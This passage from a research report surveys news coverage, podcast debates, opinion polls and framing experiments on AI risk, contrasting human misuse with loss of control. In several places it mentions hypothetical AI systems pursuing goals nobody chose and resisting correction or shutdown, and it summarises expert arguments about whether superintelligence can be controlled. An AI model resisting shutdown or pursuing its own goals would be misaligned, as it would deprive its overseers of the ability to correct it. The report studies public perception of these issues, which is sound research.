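The 7.24 percent is a share of the articles that reported a harm. Allaham and colleagues retrieved 42,853 articles, and existential risk came up in fewer than 3 percent of them. But the existential risk category leaves out some worries about control. One of their examples of societal risk is a financial system too complex for any human to understand, which could lead to "a loss of control over the financial system".

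Right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-biased ones, in 9.1 percent of articles against 6.8 percent. Left-biased outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, in 2.4 percent of articles against 0.7 percent. Outlets at both political extremes reported more risks than the least biased outlets in nearly every category. By region, Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk (9.0 percent), and North America had 6.7 percent. The unusually high figures for right-biased outlets in Oceania, 23.1 percent for existential risk and 61.5 percent for societal risk, deserve little weight because the sample had very few articles from those outlets. Three and eight articles out of 13 would produce exactly those percentages.

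GPT-4o was not a very reliable coder in this study, with an F1 score of 0.60. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a coder finds most of the items that belong in a category and adds few that don't. The researchers reread the 1,060 test summaries and judged that the model had put 155 of them in a plainly irrelevant category. Many of its other mismatches were defensible, since one summary can reasonably fit several categories. The researchers therefore reported only the six of their twelve broad categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the relevant summaries. They left out system and operational risks, among others, so the study gives no figure for ordinary malfunctions.

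The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Even if the coder missed three in ten existential warnings, their true share would be about 10 percent rather than 7, still far below 50. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press cares more about harms already happening than about the dangers of superintelligence that public figures describe.

The results only partly fit the idea that the news shows people and institutions behaving badly with AI. Deception and discrimination fit it well. But economic harm is the largest theme, and a story about translators losing work to a chatbot may blame an employer, a technology company or nobody.

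### Misuse and system safety in the United States and Britain

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used nearly the same procedure on articles from the same period in six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They lost even more articles, as their software retrieved only 17.5 percent of the 178,172 on their filtered list. They ended up with 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm, including 7,983 from US outlets and 2,114 from UK outlets.

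This time the researchers took their categories from the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks and sorts the risks into seven domains. GPT-4o handled these much better, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had labelled. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each domain. The columns add up to more than 100 because one article can mention several domains.

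| MIT domain | What it includes | US articles (%) | UK articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, inequality, concentrated power, an AI race, weak regulation, energy use | 37 | 37 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation campaigns, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud | 31 | 38 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, hateful or violent content | 20 | 21 |
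| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI with its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliable or unexplainable systems | 20 | 19 |
| Misinformation | False information that AI produces or spreads by accident | 20 | 18 |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 14 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human agency | 9 | 11 |

In the United States, misuse appeared in 31.1 percent of the articles and system safety in 20.0 percent. Misuse was more common in the other five countries, and in Britain it narrowly came first.

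The system safety domain is very broad, so its figure can make the technical problem look more prominent in the coverage than it was. One subdomain is AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is misalignment in the technical sense. Others cover systems that perform unreliably and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. A story about a driverless taxi blocking an ambulance counts the same as one about a machine resisting being switched off. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 on this domain, so better labelling would not separate these stories. The same team's figure of 6.7 percent for existential risk in North America is probably a better guide to how often the American press wrote about losing control of AI.

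Outlets also differ in the kinds of AI misuse they describe. Allaham and colleagues found that left-biased US outlets ran stories about AI that could spread far-right conspiracy theories and baseless claims of voter fraud. Right-biased outlets described a government that misuses AI to "push a leftist agenda" or to clear conservative thought from the internet. Misuse appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets, the highest share of any group.

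Discrimination also meant different things on the left and right. It appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9 percent from left-biased ones. Examples on the left included mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a face-recognition system matched her to a carjacking suspect. Examples on the right included Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, and the suspicion that ChatGPT had learned a bias against conservatives from Wikipedia. Many of these complaints are about alignment in the values sense, because the writers object to the political values in a chatbot's answers. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore both conclude from the news that AI has the wrong values, but disagree about which values are wrong.

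Left- and right-biased outlets also differed in how they covered system safety. Left-biased outlets tended to write about systems that were not good enough, such as a chatbot with guardrails that users could easily break. Right-biased outlets focused on dangerous capabilities, mass harm and "loss of control over human civilization". Allaham and colleagues illustrate this difference with examples but give no counts, and right-biased outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the US articles. The difference does fit the worldwide finding that existential risk appears more often on the right.

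The politics of AI coverage may have been different in Britain. Allaham and colleagues cite two studies. In a 2018 analysis by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, right-leaning outlets stressed economics, national security and investment, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. A 2023 study of British headlines about AI and ChatGPT found no strong polarisation.

Journalists who emphasise misuse, in stories about fraud, deepfakes and weapons, are largely passing on a concern that specialists share. Of the documents that MIT used to build its repository, 71 percent mention malicious actors and misuse, making it the third most common domain there. It came second in the news. The percentages are not comparable, since a catalogue of risks naturally covers more of them than a news story does, but the rankings are close.

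The choice of outlets also affects the results. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplied almost a quarter of the US articles, which may help explain why economic harm ranks so high. The *Guardian* supplied 38 percent of the British ones. Every article counts equally, however many people read it. If newspapers keep their longer explanatory pieces for subscribers, the method will also have missed much of the writing most likely to explain how an AI system could acquire goals nobody intended.

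*Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, analysed 300 randomly selected articles from 2024, 100 each from three leading subscription newspapers, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. It grouped them into eight frames, including "Misuse and Misinformation" and one that combines technological advances with future risks. The recurring fears were disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and existential risk. Readers of the newspapers most likely to reach a congressional office could therefore find loss of control alongside more familiar dangers. The method identifies themes well but doesn't measure how much attention each one received.

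### Who speaks in the newspapers

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, investigated who gets to speak about AI in newspapers, since chief executives, computer scientists, campaigners and politicians are likely to describe it differently. They used one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. The English-language titles were the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Guardian* and the *Sun*. Eleven trained coders read the articles and recorded every interpretation of AI and who had offered it. Of 2,594 articles, 1,588 contained at least one interpretation.

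Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations of AI in these newspapers, people from business 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Even with journalists excluded, politicians supplied only 9 percent, so legislators were a minor source of ideas about AI in this coverage.

The most common frame was progress (35.5 percent), which usually presented AI favourably, as a useful everyday technology. Scientific and technical uncertainty came next, at 16 percent, followed by economic consequences. Ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames Zai and colleagues defined in advance. They grouped predictions of apocalypse and of a golden age in a single "boon and bane" frame. Scientists often appeared in that frame, though more of them were euphoric than gloomy. As a group, campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science were the most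 inclined to predict apocalypse.

These figures give little support to the claim, made by some critics of extinction talk, that such talk crowds AI ethics out of the news. In the years covered, good news about technology dominated, and ethics had the smallest share. But the last article dates from November 17, 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the balance may have changed a great deal since.

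Zai and colleagues then analysed the same articles with software, and some of the results were very different. Politicians rose from 3.2 percent of the speakers to 32.8 percent, because the software counted people who were the subject of a sentence whether or not they had expressed an opinion. On progress and economic consequences, the human coders found mostly favourable positions and the software mostly unfavourable ones. In both analyses, progress was the most common frame and ethics the least common. Software can usually identify the subject of an article, but it is less dependable at identifying who holds which view. That caution applies to both studies by Allaham and his colleagues, although GPT-4o is a much newer kind of tool than the topic model in this comparison and may make different errors.

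### Tool or mind

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether AI is just a tool, and so do people who work with it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) identify this as one of three main disputes in how people make sense of AI. The other two are whether engineers design AI from the top down or let its abilities emerge from data, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

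One study analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, with the Twitter data ending in April 2023. A computer model grouped words that occur in similar contexts. On Twitter, one group contained "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out", and the researchers labelled it existential risk. The nearest equivalent in the newspapers included "doomsday" alongside "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". The press therefore used words about catastrophe in similar contexts to words about campaigns against weapons, which people would build and use on purpose. These word groups are suggestive, but they do not show what any particular article argued.

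The finding about tools and minds comes mainly from 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One participant, Sergio, called talk of an AI "coworker" a marketing ploy and said he still saw it as a tool. Raymond was willing to call a chatbot an "early proto-entity". Others were unsure, and several found chatbots both wonderful and frightening.

Paul, another participant, had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation, which ended in stalemate. He thought AI could not be an agent of evil when it was only doing as it was told. "Who's the bad guy, right?" he said. "Not the AI, but the person who gave the order." This is a clear example of the misuse framing from someone inside the field. If AI professionals think this way, legislators could have picked up the same idea from expert advisers without the media.

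The technical argument for loss of control also depends on the dispute over design. A reader who pictures programmers typing in rules will struggle to see how a system could end up with an aim nobody chose. Participants who disliked the bottom-up approach mostly had other complaints, such as a lack of scientific rigour and too much faith in prediction.

Anthis and colleagues also warn that a complicated message may lose its most important part as it spreads. For instance, when a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. Anthis and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start the company. They did not measure whether frames cause such decisions, and their participants, recruited on LinkedIn,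 are not a sample of the public or of journalists.

### Radio and television

Evidence on broadcasting is scarce. The best-known UK figures come from Be Broadcast, a communications agency that examined more than 80,000 mentions of AI over eight months of radio and television. According to Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative*, the agency classed 52 percent of the coverage as alarmist, with words such as "apocalypse", "threat" and "jobs on the line". Stories about opportunities, such as better healthcare, made up 18 percent.

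Jobs were the most frequent subject, followed by scams and deepfakes with 14 percent of all coverage. In reports on education, ChatGPT accounted for 70 percent of the mentions, nearly always in connection with cheating. The agency found that national programmes set the agenda by presenting AI as an existential risk or a flashpoint, and that talk stations such as LBC and TalkTV turned those headlines into phone-ins about everyday concerns. Regional stations mostly followed the national ones, and covered AI when there was a scam or a local story about jobs.

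If that description is right, British audiences do hear about loss of control, but only as a dramatic headline before the discussion turns to work and fraud. Listeners to a phone-in about whether robots will take their jobs don't learn why an AI system might resist correction.

The figures have serious weaknesses. "Alarmist" covers both the end of the world and job losses, so the 52 percent does not measure how often broadcasters discussed losing control. Prolific North does not explain how the agency classified the material, and it uses "mentions" and "segments" interchangeably, although a single segment could contain dozens of mentions. Be Broadcast also has a commercial interest in its recommendation that brands supply broadcasters with more positive stories about AI, because it specialises in broadcast media.

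None of this can substitute for a study of American television. The six-country study includes written articles from the websites of CNN, NBC News and CNBC, but not their broadcasts. A senator who watches cable news every evening may see a very different selection of AI stories from the one on the channel's website.

### Arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast

Podcasts can spend far more time on the technical problem than a news bulletin can, and at least one popular show has. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show about science, technology and politics. The episodes run from April 2018 to March 2026, so this evidence is much more recent than the newspaper counts.

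To find the specific points on which people disagree about AI, the researchers split each transcript by guest and used language models to extract every conclusion about AI's effects, along with the reasons for it. Two models did each task independently and a third combined their answers. The models also supplied premises that guests had left unstated and sorted all the premises into types, such as facts, forecasts, causes and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning. They found no invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of the chains.

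The show produced 1,943 conclusions about AI. Of these, 209 were about existential risk, 120 about employment and 98 about human relationships. Existential risk divided the guests more than any other topic, with 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

Pessimists mostly warned about loss of control. Their most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. They also often argued that the technology would advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Ten optimists answered that there was no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Others said that AI would lack the drives that might lead it to do harm, because people design it, whereas animals evolved.

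Two guests made detailed, opposing arguments about the risk from advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more while it kept modifying itself. He argued that mathematical proofs of correctness could approach certainty but never reach it, and that a mistake with an existential risk would allow no second chance. In another episode, Yann LeCun said he expected capabilities to arrive gradually and breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gained a decisive lead. He added that if a hostile AI tried to manipulate people, their own AI assistants would block it like a spam filter.

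Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This was typical of the show. When Koçak and colleagues compared opposing arguments on existential risk, 40.1 percent of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 25.7 percent concerned forecasts and only 11.1 percent concerned values. A regular listener would have heard a real debate about whether advanced AI can be controlled, but very little about people using it to do harm.

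It is only one programme, however, and an unusual one. Many of its guests are AI researchers, and its three-hour interviews suit people who like to explain how things work. The study does not report how many legislators or aides listen, or what they remember.

For other podcasts, even the amount of AI talk is uncertain. Dollman (2025), in *AI Talk as a Fraction of Podcast Discourse*, collected the full histories of 80,000 Hours, All-In, The Ezra Klein Show and Hard Fork. All-In is politically relevant because one of its hosts, David Sacks, was by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Dollman found that 80,000 Hours had given a growing share of its episodes to AI, and was surprised by how few episodes of The Ezra Klein Show were about it. But this was an unfinished course project, and Dollman had not yet measured how much of the discussion concerned safety or any particular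 policy.

### How to measure a podcast's influence

Counting how often an argument appears does not show whether it persuades anyone. A podcast's effect on its audience is especially hard to study because people choose shows that suit them, so listeners who agree with a host may have agreed before they started listening. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026) found a way around this problem in *The Joe Rogan Effect*. They studied voting among young American men, not AI, but their design is a useful model.

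Joe Rogan hosts the most popular podcast in the United States and is also the leading commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which holds mixed martial arts events around the country. When a UFC event comes to town, local people hear more about Rogan for reasons unrelated to their politics. Google searches for Rogan rose nearby during the quarter of the event, and young men there watched or listened to him more often, according to tracking data from people's devices.

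The researchers then used official records of who had voted in which party's primary. They compared counties before and after a UFC event with counties that had not had one. An economic boom might both attract an event to a city and change the city's politics, so they also compared men aged 19 to 28 with women and older men in the same places. A boom should affect all these groups, but Rogan's audience is mostly male and relatively young.

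Part of the design uses a change in Rogan's views. He mostly favoured Bernie Sanders in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns and Donald Trump in 2024, according to software that classified transcripts of the show. After UFC events, young men's participation in Republican primaries, relative to the other groups, rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the Trump period and fell by about 1.5 points in the Sanders elections. There was no clear effect on average across all elections.

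That reversal is hard to explain without Rogan. Trump has close ties to the UFC and often attends its events, so the fights themselves might win him votes, but they would hardly win any for Sanders. The pattern did not appear with NASCAR races or boxing matches, or with UFC events before elections in which Rogan had backed nobody.

These findings still call for some caution. In the 150 days after an event, the chance that a young man tuned in to Rogan on a given day rose by about half a percentage point relative to other groups, which adds up to less than one extra day of listening per young man over the whole period. For so little listening to move primary voting by 2.5 points, either a small number of new listeners changed their behaviour a great deal, or the events also affected young men in some other way. The tracking data also begin only in 2022, so for the Sanders years the only evidence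 of greater attention to Rogan comes from Google searches.

Ash and colleagues note that podcasts like Rogan's remain under-studied compared with newspapers and television. Such podcasts might matter more than their political content suggests. Only 8.5 percent of the transcript segments from Rogan's podcast carried a political slant, against a third to two-thirds on cable news programmes, but listeners who came for comedy or sport heard the politics from someone they already trusted. Warnings about AI could reach people the same way, including people who would never buy a book on the subject.

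An AI version of the study would need a show that had clearly changed its position on AI risk, or two shows with opposite positions. It would also need something that increased the audience in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could use Koçak and colleagues' transcript methods to identify what listeners had heard, including whether a guest blamed criminals, companies or the system itself.

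The effect on legislators would be harder to measure. Voter files contain millions of people, while Congress has 535 voting members, who seldom vote on AI. State legislatures have more members and more bills, but few of those members are men under 29, the group in which the effect of a UFC event appeared. A researcher could instead check whether constituents' letters and calls to a legislator's office change after a surge in local podcast listening. That would measure pressure from constituents, and only indirectly what the legislator had come to understand about AI.

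## What the public fears and whether framing changes it

By late 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI, and many feared that it could act on its own to harm people. So the public does fear loss of control, which popular accounts supposedly leave out. But when a pollster made respondents choose, more of them feared people using AI to do harm than AI agents acting by themselves.

### The mood in 2026

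Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Another 27 percent said the pace was "about right", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

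A poll with different answer options found nearly the same majority. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an option, which 16 percent chose, and 63 percent still said "too quickly". The extra option seems to have drawn people who would otherwise have accepted the pace or wanted it faster.

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation. A senator could cite the first result as support for a shutdown bill, but "human control" could also mean that a doctor checks a diagnosis or that an officer approves a missile strike. One voter, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, talked about work when a reporter asked him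 about AI in an open conversation. He told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys because a single poll can mislead. It includes only probability surveys, in which the pollster selects people at random, and excludes panels that anyone can join. The samples ranged from 1,320 to 3,488 adults, interviewed between March and October 2026. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

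The size of the gap depended on the answers each poll offered. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 9 percent were more excited, while 52 percent were more concerned and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, without a middle answer, and 34 percent expected more good. A politician could therefore make voters seem more favorable to AI by quoting Quinnipiac rather than Pew, although neither poll found a positive majority.

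Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from the news counts, since right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-biased ones. But those counts end in October 2024, and few Americans may read those outlets. Party loyalty may also matter more than coverage. President Trump has opposed slowing down AI, and some Republicans may have followed him.

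### Two questions in one poll

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) has the best evidence on misuse and loss of control because the same national sample of adults answered questions about both. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 73 percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent), while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

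Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Two percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

A campaigner could cite the survival question to show that voters dread superintelligence, while a sceptic could cite the comparison to show that they dread criminals and hostile governments. The same people answered both questions, so the contrast cannot be due to different samples or dates.

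The survival question does not mention a cause. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus can answer "very concerned" without having thought about a machine with its own goals. So the 73 percent does not measure how many people fear loss of control. Roser goes too far in concluding from it that most Americans "believe there is a risk" to human survival, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without having a settled belief about it.

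The comparison question has the opposite weakness. It makes people rank two dangers, so a person who is terrified of both counts only once. Even so, one adult in three put autonomous agents first. Quinnipiac polled people after a spate of warnings about rogue agents, which may have raised the figure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

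Neither option in the comparison covers institutional harm. A bank that buys an unreliable AI agent, or a school district that fires teachers based on a flawed score, isn't using AI "to do harm to humanity". Yet distrust of companies was more common than either fear. Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed.

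### How strong the wording is

People answer questions about the end of humanity very differently depending on how certain the disaster sounds. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a September poll about the risk of destruction. YouGov asked about technology in general in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), written for the magazine The Argument, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters, interviewed between May 29 and June 3, on whether extinction was likely.

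| Poll | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | See a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

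Wording must explain some of the range, because "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end", but it doesn't explain all of it, because the samples and dates also differ. In the YouGov survey, concern about nearer dangers was about twice as common as concern about the end of the human race. Eighty-four percent worried about the effect of technology on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance. A pollster who asked voters only about those three topics would conclude that they fear misuse and intrusive institutions.

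Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on how people rank political issues. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about 2 percent both thought it likely and named AI. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the 6 percent among all voters, though the figures are rounded and the comparison is rough. Jain's headline that voters who expect extinction "don't care" overstates the result, because a voter with two more urgent problems, such as rent and medical bills, may care about AI and still leave it off the list.

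None of these questions uses the word "alignment", so they don't show how many voters have heard it or what they think it means. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of specialists, uses a definition that combines the technical and values senses, as many expert definitions do. Asked to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI, which is close to the view of voters who blame people and companies.

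### The distraction argument

The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms also appears in scientific journals and in parliament. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material.

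*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the steps the argument needs. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. Supporters must show that the hype grew, that extinction talk caused the growth, and that the hype then reduced attention to present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

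Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI destroying humanity makes people less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

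Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

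Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3, they used all three measures.

The existential headlines raised fears of catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table compares ratings of immediate harms between people who read these headlines and the control group, which bears on whether the headlines distract from those harms. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance,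 and with that many tests some will look positive by luck, so the table gives P-values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
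| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven differences go against the distraction argument. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and deserves more attention than the paper's title gives it. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not one as large as in Study 2. The studies could differ by chance or because of a difference between countries, since half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none of those in Study 3 were.

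In every group, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact. The answers themselves are less reliable than the differences between groups, because participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys. The answers also date from 2024, before the warnings of 2026.

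### Months of coverage and hours of committee time

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people less concerned about biased software. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a year of news, because participants read five items once and answered questions in the same survey. Repeated warnings might lose their effect, or they might slowly change which subject comes to mind when someone hears "AI". McCombs and Shaw's agenda-setting work examined how people rank issues after sustained coverage, which a single reading cannot reproduce.

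Another limitation is that the control group read no headlines, so the experiments did not test whether extinction stories distract readers by displacing other coverage. In a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction takes the place of another story, perhaps an investigation into a faulty benefits algorithm, and readers who miss the investigation may not learn of the problem. To test for this, researchers would have to give people a fixed number of stories and replace some of those about present harms with ones about extinction.

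Legislators face a sharper version of this trade-off. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that spends its only AI hearing of the month on superintelligence cannot also spend it on hiring software. Staff hours and research budgets are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

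Events in 2023 offer mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction draw policymakers' attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI followed a spring of such warnings but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November devoted most of its risk sessions to extreme dangers, although its organisers said that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. Two examples cannot settle the question, and nobody knows what the order or the summit would have contained without the warnings.

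### Which messages move people to act

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously want to talk about it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They come from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk.

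They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that a clumsy chatbot could soon become dangerous. And a story about human extinction doesn't connect to a listener's own life the way a story about a son's job or a daughter's chatbot would.

The researchers then tested messages on 1,063 people. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers also used surveys in five countries to identify two especially receptive groups, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". They hope that worry about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for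 rules that also reduce the larger risks.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Message tests usually record how people react to a text or what they say they would do, and many who say they would write to their representative never will. With 1,063 participants, the smaller demographic groups must have contained few people, so a result that holds "across all demographics" is less impressive than it sounds. A message about extinction could also lose to one about children because it was written worse. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a report on a different message experiment, suggests that concern depends partly on how the risks are described, and recommends vivid, human stories.

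Jain's finding supports the paper, since voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. The AP-NORC poll fits less well, because voters rated human control of AI as highly as protecting workers. The two results could both hold if human control appeals to people when nobody mentions extinction. A message about control is the closest to the technical problem of alignment, but it fits poorly into Trippenbach and colleagues' contrast between extinction and everyday harm.

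The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years while campaigners talked more about extinction. Concern might have fallen further without the campaign, or the new chatbots on people's phones might have made AI seem ordinary, so the drop need not mean the campaign failed. In the United States, at least, such concern was widespread by September 2026.

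Other studies suggest that extinction messages can change minds, at least for a short time. Wilson ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and asking them how much their views have changed is less reliable than measuring those views before and after.

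*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured views before and after a talk and discussion in a Harvard series on science books. The audience's median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew least about the subject changed their views most. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and half of them already put the risk at 50 percent or more beforehand. The results show that a long explanation can change the views of an interested audience, but not whether anyone later joined a campaign or called a senator.

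Persuading people is different from mobilising them, so Trippenbach and colleagues may be right about what mobilises people even if extinction messages persuade well. But under their strategy, parents alarmed about chatbots will probably ask for age checks and parental controls, and truck drivers will ask for limits on driverless trucks. None of these measures would help an operator shut down an AI system that resists. If pressure from constituents does move politicians, campaigners who fear loss of control could win several laws this way without getting the one they want.

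## What studies of legislators show

Legislators respond to stories about AI, and most of those who answered a survey in 2021 and 2022 considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The academic studies behind these findings included no questions about loss of control. The most direct evidence on that comes from an adviser to a British campaign group, who found that most of the lawmakers she briefed knew little about AI of any kind, which is different from having absorbed a particular picture of its risks.

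### Six emails to every state legislator

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, ran a field experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they sent each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random.

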